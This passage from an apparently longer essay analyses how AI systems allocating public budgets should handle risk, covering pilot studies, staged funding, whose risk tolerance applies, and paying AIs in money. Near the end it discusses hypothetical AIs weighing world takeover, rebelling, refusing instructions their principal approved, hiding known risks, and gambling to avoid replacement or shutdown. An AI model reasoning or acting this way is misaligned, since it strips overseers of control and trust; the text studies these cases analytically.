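Suppose a pilot costs 5 per cent of the budget, or 500 million dollars, and returns nothing but reveals which forecast is right. The system then invests the remaining 9.5 billion in whichever option has the higher expected value. If forecast A is right, it chooses the speculative option, for an expected return of 0.95 × 4.675, or 4.44 dollars per dollar of the original budget. If B is right, it also chooses the speculative option, for an expected return of 1.40. If C is right, it chooses the known option, for a return of 1.24. The average across the three forecasts is 2.36, compared with 1.95 for investing in the speculative option immediately.

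The value of information is how much the expected result improves when the system can choose after learning something. If the pilot were free, the average return would be 2.48, so knowing the right forecast is worth 0.53 dollars per dollar, or 5.3 billion dollars of benefit. All of this comes from forecast C, where the system gets 1.3 instead of an expected return of −0.29. A pilot that could only distinguish A from B would be worth nothing to an expected-value maximiser, because it would fund the technology in either case. It would be worth spending up to about 21 per cent of the budget to learn the right forecast.

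The pilot also gives the principal an option in the financial sense, the right to fund the main project if the news is good without any obligation to do so if it is bad. Greater uncertainty makes this option more valuable. If forecast A's expected value were 1 dollar higher and forecast C's were 1 dollar lower, investing immediately would still return 1.95 on average, but the average return with a pilot would rise from 2.36 to 2.68.

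The economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman worked out how far this can go. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) consider a project that pays nothing until it is complete, but whose sponsor learns more about the final benefit at every stage and can stop at any time. Let K be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit and σ the standard deviation of the benefit. Under their assumptions, the sponsor should continue when

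K < E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ.

Suppose finishing would cost 100 million dollars. A sponsor who had to commit all the money immediately would need an expected benefit above 100 million. If the sponsor can stop partway and σ is 50 million, an expected benefit of about 79 million is enough. If σ is 200 million, the sponsor should start even when the expected benefit is as low as −104 million. That sponsor will probably never finish the project, but is paying for a few stages to see whether the technology turns out much better than expected.

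### Which rules would pay for the pilot

The table compares the three plans. For minimax regret, lower figures are better.

| Rule | Known option | Speculative option now | Pilot first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.36 | Pilot |
| Smooth rule, κ = 1 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 1.70 | Pilot |
| Hurwicz, 80% on the worst forecast | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.88 | Pilot |
| Minimax regret | 3.38 | 1.59 | 0.23 | Pilot |
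| Maxmin expected utility | 1.30 | −0.29 | 1.24 | Known |
| Median of the whole plan | 1.30 | 0 | 1.24 | Known |
| Maximin | 1.20 | −4 | −3.80 | Known |

Some rules that gave different answers when the system had to commit immediately give the same answer once it can run a pilot. At these settings, the smooth rule and Hurwicz's rule ranked the speculative option below the known one under immediate commitment, but both now rank the pilot first. Maxmin expected utility still ranks the known option first, though by only about 0.06.

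That small gap never closes completely. If forecast C is right, the pilot only confirms a choice the system would have made anyway, so a system using maxmin expected utility will pay nothing for it. Savage made a similar objection in 1954, that someone using the worst-case approach might ignore even extensive information. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Giovanni Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw, but Sadler finds it less vulnerable. In some problems no experiment has any value to someone who guards against the worst expected result, but one can always devise a hypothetical experiment that someone minimising regret would pay for. Sadler adds that even someone who uses a single set of probabilities will sometimes refuse to pay for relevant evidence.

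A principal who needs 1.3 could defend refusing the pilot. But it would give up an expected return of 4.44 under forecast A to avoid losing 0.065 under forecast C. That seems too cautious for a public budget unless the principal is almost sure that C is right.

Suppose a more informative pilot reveals whether the technology will succeed, so the system funds it only in that case and otherwise chooses the known option. The expected return is then 5.37 under forecast A, 2.65 under B and 1.53 under C. This beats both original options under every forecast, so the pilot passes Kanyako and colleagues' dominance test, and a system using maxmin expected utility would also accept it. A system using maximin would still refuse, because the technology might fail and leave only 95 per cent of the money for the known option. The worst-case return is now 0.06 lower than if the system had chosen the known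 option at once.

Another way to learn is to spread the money at first and concentrate it later. Gavin, in *We can do better than argmax*, a forum post about charitable priorities, recommends a formula called softmax, which gives each option a share proportional to exp(value ÷ T). The "temperature" T starts high and falls as the funder learns. In the running example, a T of 1 puts 66 per cent of the money into the speculative option, and a T of 0.25 puts in 93 per cent. Gavin also warns against switching back and forth whenever two estimates swap rank, since each switch can waste years of work. The formula is reasonable for a community with many options, but it doesn't account for how much the funder would learn from each dollar, and in the running example all the learning comes from a pilot costing 5 per cent of the budget.

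### When a pilot is not worth its cost

A real pilot can give the wrong result. Suppose this one should give a good result if forecast A or B is right and a bad one if C is right, but is correct only 80 per cent of the time. The expected return then falls from 2.36 to 2.03. The pilot has to be correct about 75 per cent of the time to be worth its cost. Below about 69 per cent, even a free pilot would be worthless, because the system would still prefer the speculative option after a bad result.

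The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified a general form of this effect in 1984. They gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has almost no value, so spending a little on evidence can be worse than spending nothing or a lot. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the pattern depends on how the amount of information is measured. With one natural measure, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A principal should therefore ask what result would change the decision, and whether the pilot is good enough to produce it.

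Small trials may also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A small test of solar geoengineering could show how particles behave in the air, but probably not how rainfall would change across a continent. A test large enough to show that might itself disrupt rainfall. If the pilot in the running example caused the full damage whenever the technology was harmful, the expected return under forecast C would fall from 1.24 to 0.44. The average would still be about 2.1, so an expected-value maximiser would go ahead, but a cautious principal would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

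Irreversible steps remove the option to stop. The sponsor in Roberts and Weitzman's model can accept a negative expected benefit because it would abandon a bad project before suffering the loss. Nobody can do that after releasing an organism that spreads by itself. For such a technology, acting now must have a higher expected value than waiting, not just than never acting. In the running example, the speculative option has a higher expected value than the known one (1.95 against 1.3), but a lower one than waiting for the pilot.

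Waiting also has disadvantages. If benefits lose 3 per cent of their value for each year of delay and the money earns nothing in the meantime, the advantage of waiting disappears once the pilot takes more than about six years. The effects of delay can also be irreversible if warming causes damage that the technology could have prevented but cannot undo.

### Staged funding in practice

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a programme of the American aid agency USAID, funded projects in stages. A pilot could receive up to 100,000 dollars, a rigorous test up to 1 million and an expansion up to 15 million. The economist Michael Kremer, DIV's scientific director, reported results for its early portfolio of 43 awards to 41 innovations in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023).

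The whole portfolio cost 16 million dollars, including administration. Through 2019, five of the innovations had produced net benefits of 281 million dollars, so the portfolio returned at least 17 dollars per dollar even if the rest were worthless. One of the five awards was 430,000 dollars for cheap reading glasses, which had raised tea pickers' productivity by 22 per cent in a trial. Kremer assumed half that gain, credited DIV with only 5 per cent of the benefit because others had also invested, and estimated a benefit of 31.8 million dollars.

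Early awards did not seem to be wasted. Of the 24 pilots, 17 per cent led to innovations that reached more than a million people, compared with 25 per cent of the 18 tests. The difference between stages was not statistically significant. The pilots cost 2.4 million dollars in total and reached about 20 million people, while the only expansion award cost 7.4 million dollars and reached 2.2 million people. These counts don't measure how much each person gained.

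Kremer's update in the Center for Global Development's *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation* (2025) put the return on innovations that grew through direct grants at 39 to 1, assuming that their benefits keep growing until 2030 and then stop. He called the figures very preliminary.

These high returns are weak evidence for staging itself. Kremer helped develop some of the innovations, his method doesn't estimate what would have happened without DIV, and there is no comparison with a similar fund that committed all its money at once. A few successes account for most of the measured benefit, which would also be true of a hits-based funder that used no stages. Reading glasses and road-safety stickers also have a far lower risk of harm than the speculative option.

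Staging works only if the sponsor is willing to stop. If it funds the main project whatever the pilot shows, the expected return is 1.86, worse than with no pilot. By expected value, the pilot still pays for itself if the sponsor stops in at least a fifth of the cases where forecast C is right. But under forecast C, even a 50 per cent chance of continuing cuts the expected return from 1.24 to 0.48. A principal can reduce this risk by fixing the stopping condition in the AI system's instructions before the pilot begins, when fewer people have jobs or reputations that depend on the decision.

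Another method is to promise the money in advance and pay only for verified success. An August 2026 list of such proposals from the Center for Global Development includes about $700 million for a vaccine to reduce methane emissions from livestock, with estimated benefits of more than 12 times the cost. Paying only for success moves the cost of failure to the developers, who must find their own money for early research. It does not protect outsiders from harm unless the definition of success includes safety and somebody can stop a dangerous trial.

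## Whose tolerance for risk the AI should apply

A government, the company that built its AI system and the farmers who would suffer if rainfall changed could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about the speculative option. The AI has to apply some attitude to risk when it chooses, which could be the principal's, that of the people who bear the outcomes, or a default set by the developer. The AI could also be risk-neutral and apply no caution.

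The table gives each candidate an invented attitude to risk, expressed as the exponent in Buchak's risk-weighted formula. An exponent of 1 is neutral, and a higher one is more cautious. The values use the equal-weight average forecast.

| Whose attitude | Exponent | Value of the speculative option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (risk neutrality) | 1 | 1.95 | Speculative |
| The principal's | 1.1 | 1.39 | Speculative |
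| The developer's default | 1.5 | 0.07 | Known |
| The people exposed to harm | 2 | −0.62 | Known |

### One rescue or a hundred

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the AI stands in for. An AI that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for humans, and she calls the problem of deciding which humans the moral proxy problem. They may be the individuals who would otherwise have made each decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or people who control many such systems at once, such as designers and regulators.

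Thoma's argument starts with a single choice, in which an automated rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Going to the second has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives saved, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Going to the second would still have the higher expected value if the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent, and she finds it very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain in that case.

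Diminishing value can't explain this caution, because every life counts equally in the example. The rescuer dislikes the possibility of saving nobody, and Thoma thinks people can reasonably differ in how strongly they dislike it. Designers usually build an AI by writing a function that scores the possible outcomes, then programming or training the system to maximise its expected score. This makes the AI neutral about risks to that score, whatever the user's attitude to risk. An AI acting for a cautious rescuer would need a different design, perhaps with a risk setting the user could adjust.

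Thoma then supposes that the designer must set a single policy for 100 independent choices of this kind. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. The cautious policy now seems unreasonable, since it is almost certain to save fewer people.

She finds the same pattern in a driving example. A self-driving car has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

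So an AI that stands in for one user should sometimes be cautious, while an AI that stands in for everyone who controls or regulates a whole fleet should be risk-neutral in each choice. These positions are consistent because the individual user never faces the compound choice. The designer also can't claim that cautious users would all agree to neutrality for their mutual benefit, because in Thoma's examples one user's odds stay the same whatever the other systems do. Drivers, by contrast, might agree to a common driving style that prevents traffic jams.

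The people waiting for rescue may see it differently from the rescue centre's operator. If they did not know which accident they would be in, they would have good reason to want a risk-neutral centre, like the drowning people in Carlsmith's example.

Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If AI systems copy individual caution, their designers must knowingly accept almost certainly worse overall results. If the systems are risk-neutral, companies or governments take over choices that individuals used to make, and the owner of a self-driving car may feel responsible for a decision they would never have endorsed. Many writers suggest sharing responsibility between users and designers, but Thoma points out that somebody must first decide whose version of the problem the AI will solve.

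In a shorter article for the London School of Economics, Thoma says that the right answer is not obvious and may vary with the context. A reader objected that if an individual may reasonably choose either accident, a designer cannot get a definite answer from the individual's perspective. An adjustable setting solves this when there is a user to adjust it, but the designer still has to choose a default.

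In the running example, the government spending 10 billion dollars is in the individual's position, despite its size, and the developer that supplies the same system to 100 governments is in the designer's. The argument from repetition therefore gives the developer a reason to prefer risk neutrality but, like Zhao's version, is much weaker for a single commitment of this size.

### When the systems share their mistakes

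The smaller the risky option's average advantage, the more repetitions it takes before risk neutrality is almost certain to do better. In the version with a 34 per cent chance, a team that always chose the second accident would still have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people over 100 rescues than a team that always chose the first. It would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that chance down to 1 per cent.

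Thoma also assumes that the choices are independent, but copies of one AI system would probably share their mistakes. Suppose the 50 per cent estimate for the second accident is an average of two possibilities. There is a two-thirds chance that the true figure for every rescue is 60 per cent, and a one-third chance that it is 30 per cent.

The risky policy still saves 150 people per 100 rescues on average, but its chance of saving fewer than 100 rises from well below 0.5 per cent to about 26 per cent. More repetition now increases the chance that the risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one, to about 33 per cent over 10,000 rescues, for the same reason that adding projects could not protect the budget when they all shared one forecast.

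A risk-neutral person has no reason to change their mind, since the average is the same. But the part of the argument that could persuade a cautious person was the near-certainty of doing better, which no longer holds.

Even weak correlation between investments makes the speculative option much riskier. If the returns on any two investments have a correlation of 0.1, the average return on 10,000 equal investments varies as much as the average return on ten independent ones. The standard deviation of that average is about 2.5 dollars per dollar spent, nearly four times the 0.65 dollars by which the speculative option's expected return exceeds the known option's.

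Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated with one another, as in flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs. They also expect a few companies and a few AI systems to dominate at first, so a handful of designs could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. This is a problem for the repetition argument. A developer can think about the aggregate only because one design controls many choices, which also makes those choices likely to go wrong together.

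A developer who wants to rely on repetition should therefore show that the errors are close to independent, not only that there are many decisions. If 100 governments all fund fusion on the advice of one system, their decisions are closer to a single bet than to 100 separate ones.

### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two designs for an AI that acts for somebody else. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user may be able to choose among several such tools, as savers choose between pension funds.

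The better design depends partly on why the user's attitude to risk matters. An adviser might stake a cautious saver's whole pension on an extremely risky bet that pays off and leaves the saver slightly richer. The saver has lost nothing they value if their caution was only a way to protect their money, but they have lost something if they also cared about not having their pension gambled with. The first view allows an AI to use a different attitude when this gives better results, while the second favours a proxy that applies the user's own attitude.

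A developer can compromise between the two designs. The AI can copy its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is reckless, or it can start from a default and adjust partway towards the user's. The developer can also set different attitudes for different decisions, so that the AI is more careful with a large investment than with a restaurant booking.

A proxy works only if the developer can find out the user's attitude to risk. Economists often measure this by asking people to choose between imaginary lotteries, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on that method. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. Which people appear most cautious also depends on the method used, so a precise curve fitted to a user's answers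 could reflect the choice of questions more than the user's attitude.

Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in people's behaviour and their simple descriptions of themselves. Thomas Dohmen and co-authors surveyed about 22,000 people in Germany and found that a general question about willingness to take risks was a fairly reliable guide. The answers also predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in health, driving, careers and finance were correlated, and a single underlying trait explained about 60 per cent of the variation. Because the rest was unexplained, a developer should be careful about using how early someone arrives at the airport to infer how much risk they would accept in their pension.

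They therefore suggest starting with a rough category for the user's risk tolerance, based on a scale from 0 to 10, then adjusting it separately for each kind of decision. After a bad result, the AI could, for example, tell the user that it had a 20 per cent chance of happening and ask whether to keep making such choices.

These methods were designed for individuals, and a government is harder to assess. Its ministers may give different answers, and an election may replace all of them before a fusion plant opens. Its past funding decisions could be better evidence, if the record includes the proposals it rejected. But a ministry that rejected risky projects may have disliked risk or doubted the estimates. An AI that mistook that doubt for a dislike of risk would be too cautious once it had better estimates.

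On balance, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool. It avoids much of the measurement problem, allows developers to exclude reckless settings, and makes it easier to publish each setting's track record. They illustrate it with a table from the brokerage Charles Schwab, which presents a choice that an investor can understand without knowing any decision theory. Between 1970 and 2014, Schwab's hypothetical conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year and lost at most 14 per cent, while the aggressive one returned 10 per cent and lost at most 44.4 per cent.

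A similar menu for the running example could show what happens when the AI divides the budget. The figures again use the equal-weight average.

| Share in the speculative option | Average return | Return if it fails | Return if it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 0.65 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 1.95 | 0 | −4 |

The menu makes the principal's decision clearer, but it depends on the same uncertain forecasts, and a new technology has no 44-year record to check them against. The developer also influences the decision by leaving options out. Few people would object if it excluded an AI that would spend everything on lottery tickets, but a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might also exclude settings that a well-informed government would reasonably want. OpenAI, which has an interest in how responsibility is divided between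 developers and users, funded the work by Clatterbuck and colleagues through a research grant.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

Both designs focus on the user, but a public investment also affects people who never chose the AI or its settings. Buchak proposes that when we choose for somebody else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For a group, she concludes that we should defer to its most cautious reasonable members.

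She supports this with the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to make them late by repairing the belts, even if all the passengers would have preferred to leave on time without them.

In the running example, Buchak's principle favours the known option if somebody affected can reasonably hold a risk attitude with an exponent above about 1.12. This is only slightly more cautious than neutral, so the condition is easy to meet. One cautious group can also decide for everyone, much as one pessimistic forecast can under maxmin expected utility. "Reasonable" has to exclude extreme attitudes, but Buchak's principle does not itself specify which attitudes are too extreme.

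Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but leaves out the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than a client lowers the client's chance of losing money but also their chance of becoming rich, and the client can reasonably complain about that. Treating the loss as more important than the missed gain is already a cautious view, so the principle partly assumes what it is meant to justify.

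This objection works well for a client whose own money is at stake, but it is weaker when one group would gain and another would be harmed. If solar geoengineering cools one continent and disrupts the rains on another, the speculative option may offer farmers on the second continent only failure or harm. Nobody would accept that, whatever their tolerance for risk. An AI that applied the average person's risk tolerance to the average outcome would overlook the fact that some people may have no chance of benefiting.

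Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably qualifies, because nearly everyone exposed to its risks also benefits from transport. If a country tested a climate technology that put its neighbours at risk, the test would not qualify unless the neighbours also benefited from the arrangement as a whole.

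Fairness also depends on how the AI spreads the risk. Thoma points out that under expected utility, as people usually apply it, harming one particular person for certain is no worse than tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives both a chance of escaping harm. An AI that makes thousands of investments could put the same poor region at risk every time and still have the best possible average, so its instructions need to limit the risk to each group as well as the total risk.

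A principal can sometimes change who bears the loss. If the government guarantees full compensation for the 40 billion dollars of possible damage, taxpayers bear the financial risk instead of the farmers. The AI should then mostly apply the taxpayers' attitude to risk, which may be close to neutral if each of them bears a small enough share, as Arrow and Lind argued. But a guarantee can't replace a life or a species, and the farmers would have to trust it for decades. When money can't repair the damage, the people exposed to it have a stronger claim to a say than anyone else whose attitude the AI might apply.

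Refusing a technology can also expose people to harm, which complicates any requirement for consent. In the earlier example of a severe climate, the known option left people badly off, and the speculative option had the better worst case. A rule that required everyone's permission only for action would leave those people at risk without asking them. It makes more sense to have a body that represents the affected people compare both options and set limits on the AI's choice.

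### An AI with money of its own

An AI could treat risks to resources it controls for itself differently from risks to its principal's money or other people's welfare. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers pay AI systems for their work and train them to be cautious about their own resources.

Making an AI averse to risk is meant to improve safety. Suppose an AI has goals its developers never intended and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of the world. If it is risk-neutral about resources, it would give up the attempt only for more than half the world's resources. A sufficiently cautious AI would prefer a small payment that it was slightly more likely to receive than control of the world.

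Forethought recommends a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its caution. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer. With α at 0.01, an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about 394 dollars to a 50 per cent chance of controlling everything.

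Forethought argues that a principal can make a risk-averse AI useful for backing speculative technology by paying it in a way that makes it risk-neutral about the principal's wealth. Hedge funds similarly design salaries and bonuses to encourage traders, who are usually cautious about their own money, to make trades that are closer to risk-neutral for the fund.

For the running example, we can work out a payment scheme that makes the AI's utility, rather than its pay, rise linearly with the principal's return. The table compares this scheme with a simple commission, using α = 0.01 and a maximum payment of 190 dollars.

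| Result for the principal | Simple commission | Adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|
| Net harm (−4) | $0 | $0 |
| Failure (0) | $22 | $11 |
| Known option (1.3) | $30 | $14 |
| Modest success (1.5) | $31 | $15 |
| Large success (30) | $190 | $190 |

With the simple commission, the AI's expected utility is about 0.256 from the known option and 0.236 from the speculative one, so it chooses the known option. With the adjusted commission, the figures are about 0.133 and 0.149, so it chooses the speculative option, as a risk-neutral principal would want. The adjusted commission makes the reward for a large success much bigger relative to the other payments, which offsets the AI's diminishing utility from each extra dollar. A principal who wanted some caution could use a scheme between the two.

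Forethought argues that becoming richer need not make the AI lose interest in its work, because diminishing utility describes only how an agent chooses between gambles and does not determine how hard it will work for another dollar. Rich people may slow down because they dislike effort, and developers can probably avoid giving an AI that dislike.

It may also take decades to learn whether the speculative option has succeeded. Forethought suggests delaying payment until people can judge the work, auditing part of it, or having another AI criticise it. Delaying payment means that the reward must be larger and the promise to pay it is harder to believe. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, a reward worth 190 dollars today would have to be about 3,300 dollars in 30 years. That is still trivial beside a budget of 10 billion, but the AI has to believe that a future government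 will pay it.

The payment scheme also cannot penalise damage beyond a certain size, because the lowest payment is zero. Suppose the AI alone knows about the 2 per cent chance of 40 dollars of damage that the forecasts omit. It would be paid zero whether the damage was 4 dollars or 40, so if it considered only its pay, it would value the speculative option at about 1.87 instead of the correct 1.15, and would choose it. The principal could reserve the zero payment for much worse outcomes, but it would have to anticipate them.

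An AI's caution about its own resources could also spread to its other goals. Forethought describes a cautious AI that cares only about human welfare and is given an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. The AI might refuse even if its principal had considered the danger and judged it worth taking. Paying the AI reduces this problem if it expects that it could still do some good with the money after a catastrophe. If it is 90 per cent sure of that, it will tolerate about a tenfold increase in the risk, but some instructions could raise a very small risk by much more.

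For that reason, Forethought advises against combining this kind of caution with the unlimited pursuit of welfare. It describes AI companies' current aims, including those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance for their systems, as loosely about following instructions within constraints. An AI with those aims would normally apply the principal's tolerance for risk when the principal states one, and the developer's constraints would limit what the AI could do to others.

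Such an AI would remain cautious even if it faced the same gamble many times, because someone with constant absolute risk aversion who rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. Suppose the rescue centre applied the same formula to lives saved, with α at 0.5. It would choose the certain rescue every time, whether it faced the choice once or 100 times, although over 100 choices the risky policy would almost certainly save more people. Thoma's cautious rescuer, by contrast, becomes willing to take the risk when the choices are combined.

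Forethought considers the stability of these cautious preferences an advantage, because an AI that reasoned its way out of them might decide to rebel. It also admits that they seem unwise by human standards. They are much easier to defend for an AI's own small income than for a public budget, where holding to them as firmly would lead to deaths.

An AI's attitude to risk can also differ from its principal's simply because the AI can run out of money when the principal cannot. Suppose it manages a fund of 100 million dollars and must shut down if it loses everything. A project has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the fund and a 40 per cent chance of losing it, for an expected gain of 20 million. If the AI expects to earn another 80 million from later projects, a 40 per cent chance of shutting down also means an expected loss of 32 million in future earnings. That is more than the expected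 gain, so it refuses the project. A government that could refill the fund and carry on with the later projects would want it to accept.

A different rule can make the same AI reckless. Suppose the government will replace it unless it returns at least 1.5 dollars per dollar. The known option can't reach that figure, while the speculative option has a 15 per cent chance of doing so even under forecast C. An AI trying to keep its position would choose the speculative option despite its expected value of −0.29. In both cases, the principal can measure the AI's attitude to risk correctly and still get the wrong decision, unless the principal also makes the AI's survival depend less on a single result.
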